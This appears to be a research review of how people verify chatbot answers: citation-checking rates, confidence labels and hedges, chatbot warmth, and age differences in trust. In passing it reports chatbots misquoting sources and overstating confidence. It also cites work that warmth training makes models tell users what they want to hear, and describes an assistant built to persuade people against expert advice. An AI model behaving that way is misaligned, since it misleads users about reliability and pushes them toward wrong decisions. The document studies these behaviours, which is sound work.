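The ratings in the two experiments agree, although this result appears to conflict with Ding's. Kim's participants also thought that sources made an answer better justified, even when it was wrong (3.90 out of 7 with sources alone, against 2.81 with nothing added), and felt more confident in their own final answers. The difference is that they then had to make a decision, and their sources, unlike random links, could help them correct a wrong answer. Every link was real and relevant, and the pages mostly had the facts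 right, so a wrong answer often appeared beside a link to a page that contradicted it. In written comments, 45 participants described going against Theta when it conflicted with its sources.

Kim's experiment is therefore close to a best case for citations. Outside the laboratory, the page cited for a wrong answer may repeat the error or not mention the point. Twenty-nine participants also wrote that they had rejected an answer because it lacked sources. That rule would lead them to discard correct answers that came without links, and it wouldn't protect them from wrong answers that had them.

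An earlier part of the research shows how a source can help. The team watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. One question was about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, and ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant first accepted its answer, then checked the sources, found the mistake and corrected it. Participants reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

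Readers can spot some errors without opening a source. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Noticing a contradiction like this takes only careful reading and perhaps some arithmetic, yet people accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, which involved only three questions, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

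### How often people open a source

Researchers have counted checks in several ways, and the results range from about one answer in four to one in a hundred.

| Study | People | What counted as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 308 US adults, answering set questions | Opening at least one source | 26% of answers with sources |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 online participants who saw citations | Resting the mouse on a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |

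Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 undergraduates use nine commercial chatbots. Participants checked references most often with ChatGPT, resting the mouse on them about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. Twelve students are too few to establish how the chatbots compare. But the students seldom opened a source even though they were asked to judge whether the answers were accurate, which should have encouraged checking. They mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

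The best evidence from daily life concerns Google's AI Overviews. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center monitor it. The researchers had recruited these adults by postal address to make the panel as representative as possible. People clicked on a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits to pages with an overview.

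That figure somewhat understates checking, because Chapekis and colleagues counted clicks on only the first three sources in each overview. People clicked on an ordinary search result on another 8% of visits, perhaps sometimes to check what they had just read. Many searches also don't need checking. But people clicked on a result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview, and they ended their browsing session more often after seeing an overview (26% against 16%). Both differences remained after the researchers allowed for the length and wording of the search. The data can't establish that the overviews caused these differences, but many people evidently read only the summary.

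For *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), YouGov surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. They were aged 18 to 86, with an average age of 46. In the survey, 947 people said they verified chatbot answers some of the time but not always, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the chatbot gave.

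These answers may all be honest, because "some of the time" covers a wide range. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 80 questions a month and checks each answer with a probability of 5%. The chance that they check at least one is 1 − 0.95^80, or about 98%, so nearly everyone with this habit could truthfully say they sometimes check, even though about 95% of answers would go unchecked. At 1% per answer, the chance would still be 55%. Ding's experiment shows the same gap on a small scale, since 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, but they checked fewer than 10% of the answers.

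People also differ widely in how often they check sources, which averages don't show. In Kim's experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could. Participants didn't check wrong answers more often than right ones, which is unsurprising if they couldn't tell which were which. When answers came without an explanation, they opened sources for 28% of both right and wrong answers. With an explanation, they opened sources for 25% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones.

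Thorough checking would also take a long time. *Sources of Truth* (2026) counted the citations in answers to English-language questions about mental health from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. The median was 10 to 12 per answer, and answers about medication averaged 44. At a minute per page, checking every page cited in a typical answer would take at least ten minutes. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said they would click on a source, but probably not if they were "in a rush".

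Checking one link is a poor way to judge a whole answer. Seo's audit found that only 13.1% of Claude Sonnet's citations misrepresented their source, but the model gave about 13 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one such citation. A reader who opened a single link at random would have roughly a one in eight chance of finding a misrepresented source. It makes more sense to check the link beside the sentence that would do the most harm if it were wrong.

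### A vitamin limit with an NHS link

Suppose Joan is 70 and takes a daily multivitamin containing 0.8 mg of vitamin A. She asks a chatbot whether she can add a cod liver oil capsule with another 0.8 mg. It tells her she can, because adults can safely have up to 3 mg a day, and puts a link labelled "NHS" after the figure. The link leads to the real NHS page on vitamin A, but the figure doesn't come from that page.

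If Joan only glances at the link, she learns that the chatbot has named a source she respects. A glance would also be enough for her to notice a link to a football club or a supplement shop. She can't learn anything about the 3 mg that way, yet citations raised trust at this stage in Ding's experiment.

If Joan clicks, she finds that the page exists, belongs to the NHS and is about vitamin A. If she stops there, without checking whether the page supports the chatbot's number, her effort will probably make her surer of the answer, though she still has no evidence for the number. A researcher who counted clicks would record her as having verified the answer.

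If she looks for the figure on the page, she finds that the NHS advises against having more than an average of 1.5 mg a day from food and supplements, because larger amounts over many years may weaken the bones. Her two supplements alone would give her 1.6 mg. To see the problem, she has to compare the numbers, not just notice that the page mentions supplements, and she may have to convert them first because labels often give vitamin A in micrograms. People in the prescribing experiments described earlier sometimes opened the right information and still followed the wrong advice.

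The 3 mg figure is the upper limit for adults in American guidelines, but the chatbot cited a British source for it. After reading the cited page, Joan knows that the NHS doesn't support the answer, but not which limit she should follow, and the warning about bones is particularly relevant at her age. Her next step would be to ask a pharmacist. If the chatbot had linked to an American page, the citation would have supported the answer, and Joan wouldn't have learned that the NHS advises a lower limit.

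### Putting the passage in the answer

Joan would have found the discrepancy much sooner if the chatbot had shown the NHS's sentence about 1.5 mg directly beneath its own sentence about 3 mg. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred designs that displayed excerpts from the source, because the excerpts took less effort to check and showed "exactly which part was taken from the source". They also preferred a panel that opened within the answer to one that popped up over it. However, they were all aged 16 to 29 and were reacting to pictures of the designs rather than using them.

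The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over references more often than they clicked them, which suggests that people will look at evidence if they don't have to leave the page. Seven of the nine chatbots let users preview a reference by hovering over it, but this is little help on a touchscreen phone. Google's overviews may also show no sources on a phone until the user taps "Show more". Warren and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people engaged more with evidence in drop-down panels. In their own experiment, icons that merely indicated sources had only small effects on people's impressions. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, because a good explanation may discourage people from looking further, but they did not test this.

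An excerpt helps only if it is genuine and fairly chosen. If the model writes out the quotation itself, it can misquote the page. Software can avoid this by copying the passage directly and confirming that the words appear on the page. A genuine passage can still mislead if the next sentence gives an exception, or if the system searches for the passage that best fits its answer and skips one that contradicts it. Excerpts might also just make an answer look more researched. Experimenters could test this by giving some people links and others excerpts, including known errors in the answers, and counting how many wrong answers each group accepts.

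Developers can also do some of the checking before the user sees an answer. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes how Wu and colleagues automated the comparison between claims and cited sources, and found about 30% of individual statements unsupported even for a version of GPT-4o with web search. A chatbot could run the same comparison on its own draft and remove or mark any citation that failed. Seo's results suggest that chatbots can also become more accurate in how they represent sources. A Perplexity model that reasoned before answering misrepresented 18.0% of its sources, compared with 34.1% for one that did not, but it was no better at choosing suitable sources. An automated check would not have solved that problem for Joan either. If the chatbot had cited the American page, the check would not have found the lower British limit.

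## Tone, stated confidence and uncertainty labels

Joan would have had a reason to open the NHS page if the chatbot had written "I'm not sure about this" beside the 3 mg figure. Phrases like this, "low confidence" labels and confidence percentages are all uncertainty cues. They are meant to show people which answers to check against a source, such as a linked page. A chatbot's tone, such as cheerfulness, can also affect how readily people accept an answer, even when the tone has nothing to do with accuracy.

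### Measured, expressed and perceived confidence

A model's measured confidence is a number that researchers calculate from the model. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues used the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For short written answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Users normally don't see these numbers. They judge how likely an answer is to be right from its expressed confidence, which is how sure the wording sounds.

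Chatbots' stated confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a study by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models from 2024 about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and asked them to include a phrase showing how sure they were. When GPT-4o used its strongest phrases, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 15% of the time overall, 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. The two Llama models were wrong 39% and 49% of the time when they used theirs. One proposed cause is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer answers that sound certain.

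Most chatbot answers contain no phrase expressing confidence or uncertainty unless the user asks for one. Rathi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people rely on these plain answers even more than on answers that stress certainty. Users can therefore take a plain statement as a sign that the chatbot is very sure.

In a second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 179 people thought an answer was less likely to be right when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of certainty).

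A hedge can have less effect on users in one language than in another. Rathi's team showed bilingual people hard geography questions with only the opening words of a chatbot's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People were more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, whose speakers hedge routinely, than on answers with equivalent hedges in English.

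### Why a cue must be lower on wrong answers

Yona and colleagues point out that a chatbot that hedged every answer would not help users choose which ones to check. Hedging at random would not help either. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and marks 15 of the 100 "low confidence". The table compares labels placed at random with labels that fall more often on wrong answers.

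| | Random labels | Informative labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers marked (of 90) | 13.5 | 9 |
| Wrong answers marked (of 10) | 1.5 | 6 |
| Chance that a marked answer is wrong | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that an unmarked answer is wrong | 10% | 4.7% |

Someone who checks only the marked answers makes 15 checks with either set of labels, but finds six errors with the informative labels and one or two with the random ones. The informative labels still miss four errors, and those wrong answers look safer than they would without labels. The informative labels have an AUC of 0.75, about the same as the measured confidence of the models Steyvers tested. Real labels based on that confidence would probably do a little worse, because sorting answers into two categories loses some of the information in the probabilities.

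Yona and colleagues argue that a model's wording should match its measured confidence, so that "I am uncertain" means the model might well give a conflicting answer if asked again. Developers could aim for this without knowing which answers are true. Matching wording to confidence would not reveal errors the model makes consistently, such as repeating a common myth, because the model would word those answers confidently too.

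To estimate the effect of matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings from cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But readers were no better at choosing an answer themselves. They had only their own knowledge to draw on, so a warning that the model was probably wrong did not give them the right answer.

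### "I'm not sure, but..."

A warning may help people more when they can look things up. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 US workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Some had no AI help. The others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong.

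One group saw these answers without hedges. A second group saw half of them with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and a third saw half of them with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

First-person hedges still helped people answer more accurately (72.8%, against 63.9% for those who saw no hedges) and made them less likely to agree with the AI (74.8% against 80.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without AI help were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

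The next table shows how often people's final answers were correct, depending on whether the AI was right.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, with no hedges at all | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
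| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

By these figures, people would be more accurate with an AI that doesn't hedge than with no AI only if that AI was right more than about 75% of the time.

Hedges placed at random don't indicate which answers are wrong, but they can prompt people to check. In the first-person group, people said they searched the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Searching would mostly confirm the right answers and overturn some of the wrong ones. These self-reported figures may be too high, since people also reported using the AI's linked sources about twice as often as they clicked on a link.

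Random hedging pays off only if the AI is wrong often enough. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the average gain from a hedge is

8.4(1 − *a*) − 3.0*a*,

which is zero when *a* is about 0.74. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, each random hedge would lower their accuracy by about 2.4 points on average. The split by right and wrong answers was exploratory, so the break-even point is rough, but the more accurate a chatbot is, the more important it is to put hedges on the right answers.

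The table also suggests that the two kinds of hedge work differently. Impersonal hedges mainly affected the answers they were attached to. People who saw first-person hedges also did better on unhedged wrong answers than people who saw no hedges, as if they had become warier of the AI in general, and they were less willing to use the system in future. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of them blamed its limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A few people in these groups thought the hedges were meant to avoid liability or make the AI seem thoughtful, which would give them little reason to check the answers.

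Later work supports only part of this result. Rathi's participants also relied less on hedged answers, but the researchers did not measure whether those who chose to look something up found the right answer. The gain in accuracy matters more to users, but the evidence for it still comes mainly from the earlier experiment, in which the AI was wrong half the time.

### Confidence labels on a single answer

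A developer can also put the cue in a label outside the text. Warren and colleagues compared several kinds of label in an experiment with 5,151 US adults aged 18 to 89 (average 47) who used generative AI at least once a month. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The errors were watering the plant every day, multiplying force by mass instead of dividing, and starting labetalol at 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

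Some answers came with a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label, in plain text or in a speech bubble. Others came with a figure of 85% or 30%. Some came with source icons, with or without wording such as "Plant experts agree". A comparison group saw only the answer. People rated their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated their trust again.

Before people learned whether the answer was right, those who had seen a right answer trusted the chatbot barely more than those who had seen a wrong one (*d* = 0.08). Afterwards the difference was very large (*d* = 1.94). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had seen a right answer would have given a higher trust rating than a randomly chosen person who had seen a wrong one about 52% of the time before learning this and 91% of the time after. Each person rated only one answer,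 so differences in how people use a rating scale would have hidden some of their ability to tell right from wrong, but most of them evidently could not judge the answer by reading it.

Among people who saw a confidence cue, trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 points after a wrong one. The larger fall may be reasonable, because people had rated the answers as fairly accurate, at about 3.7 out of 5. A right answer mostly confirmed what they expected, and those who got a wrong answer had nothing else by which to judge that chatbot's record.

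The kind of label made little difference. Plain text labels produced the highest initial trust and percentages the lowest, but the gap was small (*d* = 0.13), and no kind of label produced significantly different trust from having no label. These differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, presumably because they no longer needed a label to judge it.

The level of confidence mattered more than the format. People rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those marked as low confidence 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. The labels therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, even though right and wrong answers were equally likely to get either label. Because the labels carried no information about correctness, the experiment can't show how much well-calibrated ones would help.

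Trust also fell further on average when the cue had signalled high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors more harshly, and recommend labels that understate confidence rather than overstate it. But people who saw a high-confidence cue may have started with more trust to lose. And if many right answers carry a cautious label, people have less reason to check an answer when they see one.

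All of these results come from people rating a screenshot. They did not have to decide whether to take the drug or water the plant, and they could not search for the answer.

### What people take "85% confident" to mean

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, most of whom preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. They disagreed about what the numbers measured, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. If Joan saw "85% confident" under the chatbot's advice on vitamin A, she would act quite differently depending on which of their interpretations she used.

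| How she reads "85% confident" | What she might do |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Check it if a mistake would be serious |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Look for the part that is wrong |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | Judge whether the source is reliable |
| The chatbot has already checked the answer | Take the capsule |

The last reading is the most dangerous. One interviewee explained that a very confident answer meant "you double-checked, you verified", and concluded that there was no need to check it again, even though the cue was designed to guide verification. The interviewees were all under 30, so the study doesn't show how common each reading is, or how older adults would understand the number.

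Percentages received the lowest trust in the experiment, even though some people prefer them. This may be because people expect very high numbers. One interviewee wanted 100% for a question about health, and by that standard 85% is a warning. A developer could reduce the confusion by replacing the number with a sentence such as "About 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong", if that were true. Interviewees also wanted to know what a score was based on, and one suggested marking the parts of an answer that needed checking. Experiments on this kind of highlighting, including Li and Aral's large study, have had mixed results.

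### Medical advice that people could judge

A smaller study seems to contradict Warren's finding that people can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot. Only 19 participants were 55 or older. The exchanges covered chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. Each problem had two correct replies and one wrong one. On a seven-point trust scale, participants rated wrong advice about two points lower than correct advice.

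They still missed some errors. Between 11% and 36% agreed that a wrong reply was accurate, depending on the complaint. The most widely accepted error was the claim that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration".

Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from what people needed to know to spot the errors. Many adults know that chest pain can be an emergency, and some of the errors in Denecke and Gabarron's study were blatant. One reply told the user to ignore their heartburn because heartburn is "never dangerous". Few people know the starting dose of labetalol, so to most of them 500 mg looks as plausible as 100 mg.

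Denecke and Gabarron's participants could also compare replies. Everyone saw all 15 exchanges in the same order, and the study's numbering puts each wrong reply directly after a correct one about the same complaint. If they appeared in that order, participants who had just read that chest pain could be a heart attack would have found it easier to doubt a more reassuring reply. Warren's participants saw only one answer, which is closer to how most people use a chatbot.

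The chatbot's tone made little difference to how confident people thought it sounded. The table shows the average of the study's ratings for each type of reply, out of 7.

| Type of reply | How confident it sounded | Willingness to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confident wording (5 replies) | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Right, tentative wording (5 replies) | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Wrong, confident wording (3 replies) | 4.01 | 2.62 |
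| Wrong, tentative wording (2 replies) | 4.10 | 3.73 |

People thought every wrong reply sounded less confident than every right one, whatever its wording. They may have judged the advice first, and that judgment may have affected how confident the reply sounded to them. If so, how confident a reply sounds depends on what the reader already believes, and a hedge will add little when the advice seems obviously right or wrong.

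People were more willing to follow wrong replies that sounded tentative than wrong replies that sounded confident. This doesn't show that hedging makes errors more persuasive, because there were only five wrong replies and they concerned different complaints. They also differed in plausibility. The tentative reply about eye strain was fairly plausible, while the confident one about heartburn was absurd.

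Disclaimers such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion either. The share who said they would ranged from about 50% to nearly 90% for replies with a disclaimer, and from about 41% to nearly 90% for those without. Among replies with a disclaimer, the share was highest for the advice to ignore heartburn, which was probably reason enough to seek a second opinion. The disclaimers also varied in wording and strength, so the study is a weak test of whether they work.

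Denecke and Gabarron decided which replies were accurate without asking a clinician to check. They also recorded only what people said they would do.

### A cheerful chatbot

*The Decision to Verify* tested whether a chatbot's friendliness affects how much people rely on it, even though friendliness, unlike hedging, isn't meant as a sign of accuracy. 199 people aged 19 to 78 (average 46) answered six difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some saw answers in a neutral tone, while others saw the same answers with emojis and emotional language, opening with "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

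People's estimated odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were roughly twice as high when the chatbot was warm as when it was neutral (*p* = .030). Someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's.

The effect was significant only for wrong answers, as the researchers stress, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66 against 0.72 on the same scale) and only just missed significance (*p* = .057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people a little more agreeable in general. Across all answers, the effect on agreement was not significant (*p* = .077), and warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy when the chatbot was wrong.

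The same researchers got a different result in a later experiment with 407 people, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). Participants read experts' advice that a fictional city planning a flood barrier should set aside money for the project's risks. They decided whether to approve the budget, then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts. The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts shifted. The assistant was less persuasive when it was only warm or only tailored its explanations to people's jobs or hobbies, but when it did both, it was about as persuasive as when it did neither.

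Neither feature detectably changed people's decisions. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The scenario had no correct answer, so the experiment measures whether people defer to an AI over experts, not whether they accept errors. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly changed their decisions more often, though they trusted the assistant's competence less.

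The two experiments leave the effect of warmth on readers uncertain. Yazan and colleagues also cite work showing that training models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Their own experiments would not have detected this, because the warm and neutral chatbots gave the same answers or arguments.

### Who checked, and whether it helped

In the experiment with the cheerful chatbot, whether people checked its answers depended far more on the person than on the question. 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 visited none for any question. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, and its warmth made no detectable difference. They probably checked more than most users would, since they had agreed to install a tracking extension, were working on set questions and had a search button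 in front of them.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. The researchers call this prior trust, but they measured it after the task, so checking answers and finding errors may have lowered some people's trust. Knowledge of chatbots did not predict who checked, but people who knew more were more likely to get the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found.

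Visits to ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. The researchers suggest that people had already settled on the chatbot's answer and took a single page that agreed with it as confirmation. Such pages would have been easy to find, because the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in search results for each question. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants, which several websites also gave. Web search would probably be more useful for a question like Joan's, where an authoritative page states the limit.

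People who more often consulted other AI tools got more answers right, but each person was no more accurate on the questions where they had consulted another AI more than usual. The habit may therefore reflect some other difference between people, such as skill in judging conflicting answers, rather than a benefit from asking a second AI.

Using other AI tools was also clearly linked to accuracy only when the first chatbot was right. If the tools did help, they probably reduced underreliance by reassuring people about correct answers they might otherwise have rejected. When the first chatbot was wrong, a second one that searched the web could find the same misleading pages and repeat the wrong answer about elephants.

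## How age changes trust and reliance

Age might explain some of the difference between people who check a chatbot's answers and people who don't, and surveys suggest that older people trust AI the least. In February and March 2024, the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging surveyed 3,379 Americans aged 50 and over, and 74% had little or no trust in health information generated by AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information*. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,044 adults in Poland, who rated their trust in AI from 1 to 5. Among those who had used it for health questions, people aged 65 and over averaged 1.76, while those aged 25 to 34 averaged 4.21.

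The pattern changes when people see actual answers. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026), 1,485 Americans rated a system's answers to 20 everyday questions. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system least.

These figures all measure trust as an attitude. Most of the evidence on whether older people rely too much or too little on an imperfect adviser comes from studies of machines much simpler than chatbots.

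### What the low figures measure

The 74% in the Michigan poll mostly reflects expectations, because few respondents can have had much experience to go on. A year later, *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI* (2025), from the National Poll on Healthy Aging, found that only 14% of Americans aged 50 and over had ever used AI to get health information. It also found that 46% of its 2,883 respondents had very little or no trust in AI-generated information. The drop from 74% to 46% doesn't show that trust grew, because the later question was about information in general rather than health.

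The Polish average of 1.76 comes from 33 people. Wójcik and colleagues recruited almost entirely through Instagram, starting from an account about AI and work, and people aged 65 and over made up 4.6% of their sample, compared with about 25% of Polish adults. The age gap was far larger than in the American studies. The researchers checked the responses for odd patterns, but without timestamps or device records they couldn't rule out automated or repeated entries.

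Even if the Polish ratings are sound, they are weak evidence of what people would do. All 33 of those older people had used AI for a health question despite trusting it so little. Nobody of any age, including the young people who had rated their trust at 4 or 5, said they would trust AI over a doctor whose diagnosis contradicted its earlier suggestion.

Part of the difference between age groups may reflect who uses AI. In the 2025 Michigan poll, 70% of people who had used AI had at least some trust in its information, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. *Use of AI For Health Information and Advice* (2026), by the American health research organisation KFF, found a wider gap. Of adults who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, 69% trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not.

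Lower chatbot use alone could make older people look more sceptical. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 27% of adults under 30 use chatbots for medical advice, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. If 69% of users and 18% of non-users trusted AI in both age groups, a survey would find trust among 32% of the young (0.27 × 69 + 0.73 × 18) and 24% of the old (0.11 × 69 + 0.89 × 18). The calculation is rough because the usage and trust figures come from two organisations that defined use differently, but it produces a gap of eight percentage points without any effect of age on trust.

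### Use and confidence in 2026

In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults chosen to represent the US population. The table gives its main findings by age. The confidence row leaves out people who said they didn't use chatbots, since including them would make older people look less confident only because fewer of them use chatbots.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
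| Used a chatbot (2024) | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Use a chatbot (2026) | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use one for medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Read AI summaries above search results | 72% | 68% | 59% | 38% |
| Users who feel very or extremely confident using chatbots | 48% | 38% | 29% | 26% |
| Expect AI to affect society negatively | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |

Chatbot use among people aged 65 and over roughly doubled in two years, though Pew changed the wording of the question in between. Older people who use chatbots are at least as likely as younger users to ask about medicine. Nearly half of users aged 65 and over do so, compared with about four in ten in each of the other groups (the third row of the table divided by the second).

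More older people read AI answers in search results than open a chatbot. Another 14% of those aged 65 and over weren't sure whether they read AI summaries, so some may be relying on AI without realising it. Even people who tell pollsters they don't trust AI may have read AI-written information about their medication.

The last row shows that the phrase "trust in AI" is too broad. Adults under 30 use chatbots most and are the most pessimistic about what AI will do to society. Older people are less negative, but 21% of them are unsure, compared with 8% of the youngest group. These figures don't measure whether someone would accept a particular answer about a drug.

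Older people also doubt their ability to spot mistakes. In a 2024 KFF poll, seven in ten adults aged 65 and over were not confident that they could tell true from false information on chatbots. Among people who used AI, 54% of those under 50 felt confident, compared with 41% of those aged 50 and over. *Use of Social Media and AI For Health Information and Advice* (KFF, 2026) found the same age difference, and also found that 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly felt able to tell true from false, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never.

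The pollsters asked people for opinions of their own skill but did not test it. In Warren's experiment, people who had seen a wrong answer trusted the chatbot almost as much as people who had seen a right one. If most people are that poor at spotting errors, the older respondents who doubt their ability may be judging it more accurately than the confident young ones.

Older users also seem more likely to say they followed up with a doctor after asking AI about their health. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 36% of adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, and 21% had asked and then not followed up with a doctor. So well over half of these young users did not follow up, compared with about four in ten users of all ages. But this may be because older people find it easier to see a doctor. Among people who used AI for health, 38% of those under 30 said a major reason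 was not having a regular provider or an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

### Twenty correct answers

Cohn and colleagues, at the University of California and Google, come closer to testing how people judge an answer. Their participants were aged 18 to 77, lived in the United States and had all used voice technology before. Each participant sent 20 prewritten questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking by clicking a button. One question was whether it was safe to take Topamax, an epilepsy drug, with Tylenol, an American brand of paracetamol. The researchers had prepared every answer in advance.

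Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and risk and said whether they would check it with another source. At the end, they rated how trustworthy the system was.

The table compares each generation with the average of all four. A figure below 1 means lower odds of giving a higher rating.

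| Generation | Ages | Trustworthiness of the system | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 18–26 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Millennials | 27–42 | no clear difference | 1.38 |
| Gen X | 43–57 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Baby Boomers | 58–77 | no clear difference | 0.80 |

Trust does not rise or fall steadily with age. Baby Boomers, the oldest group, found the system about as trustworthy as the average participant did, but rated its individual answers as less accurate. If the average participant had a 50% chance of rating an answer's accuracy above a given level, a Baby Boomer would have about a 44% chance and a Gen Z participant about a 43% chance.

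Participants rated answers as slightly more accurate when they heard the voice (odds ratio 1.12), and this effect did not differ detectably by age. A pleasant voice does not make an answer more likely to be right, however. Using "I" rather than "the system" had no effect, perhaps because participants had stopped noticing a phrase that opened every answer.

As far as the researchers knew, every answer was correct, so the lower ratings from the youngest and oldest groups were misplaced doubt. With no known wrong answers, the experiment could measure trust but not calibration or discrimination, which is whether people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. When a chatbot is usually right, people who doubt it without making that distinction mostly reject good answers.

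Older people said they were more willing than younger people to check answers about medication and, to a lesser extent, health, but less willing to check answers about cooking, travel and careers. This hints that they may save their effort for questions where a mistake could hurt them. Joan, who is 70 and takes vitamin A, would fit this pattern if she looked up the safe limit but took the chatbot's word for a scone recipe. In Lee and See's terms, her trust would be specific. Cohn and colleagues point out that older adults are more likely to have an illness and take several medicines, which gives them more reason to care about these answers. But people were reporting what they intended to do, and people check far less often than they say they do.

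The sample also helps explain why the oldest group looked less sceptical than the polls suggest. The researchers required experience with voice technology, which excluded many older people who avoid such devices. They also left out everyone over 77.

### Older adults and imperfect machines

Research on self-driving cars produced the same conflicting results years earlier. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey in which 41% of older adults were very concerned about riding in a fully self-driving car, compared with 21% of younger adults. But *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak and Rovira, 2017) had found that older adults (average age 71) trusted automation described in short scenarios more than students did.

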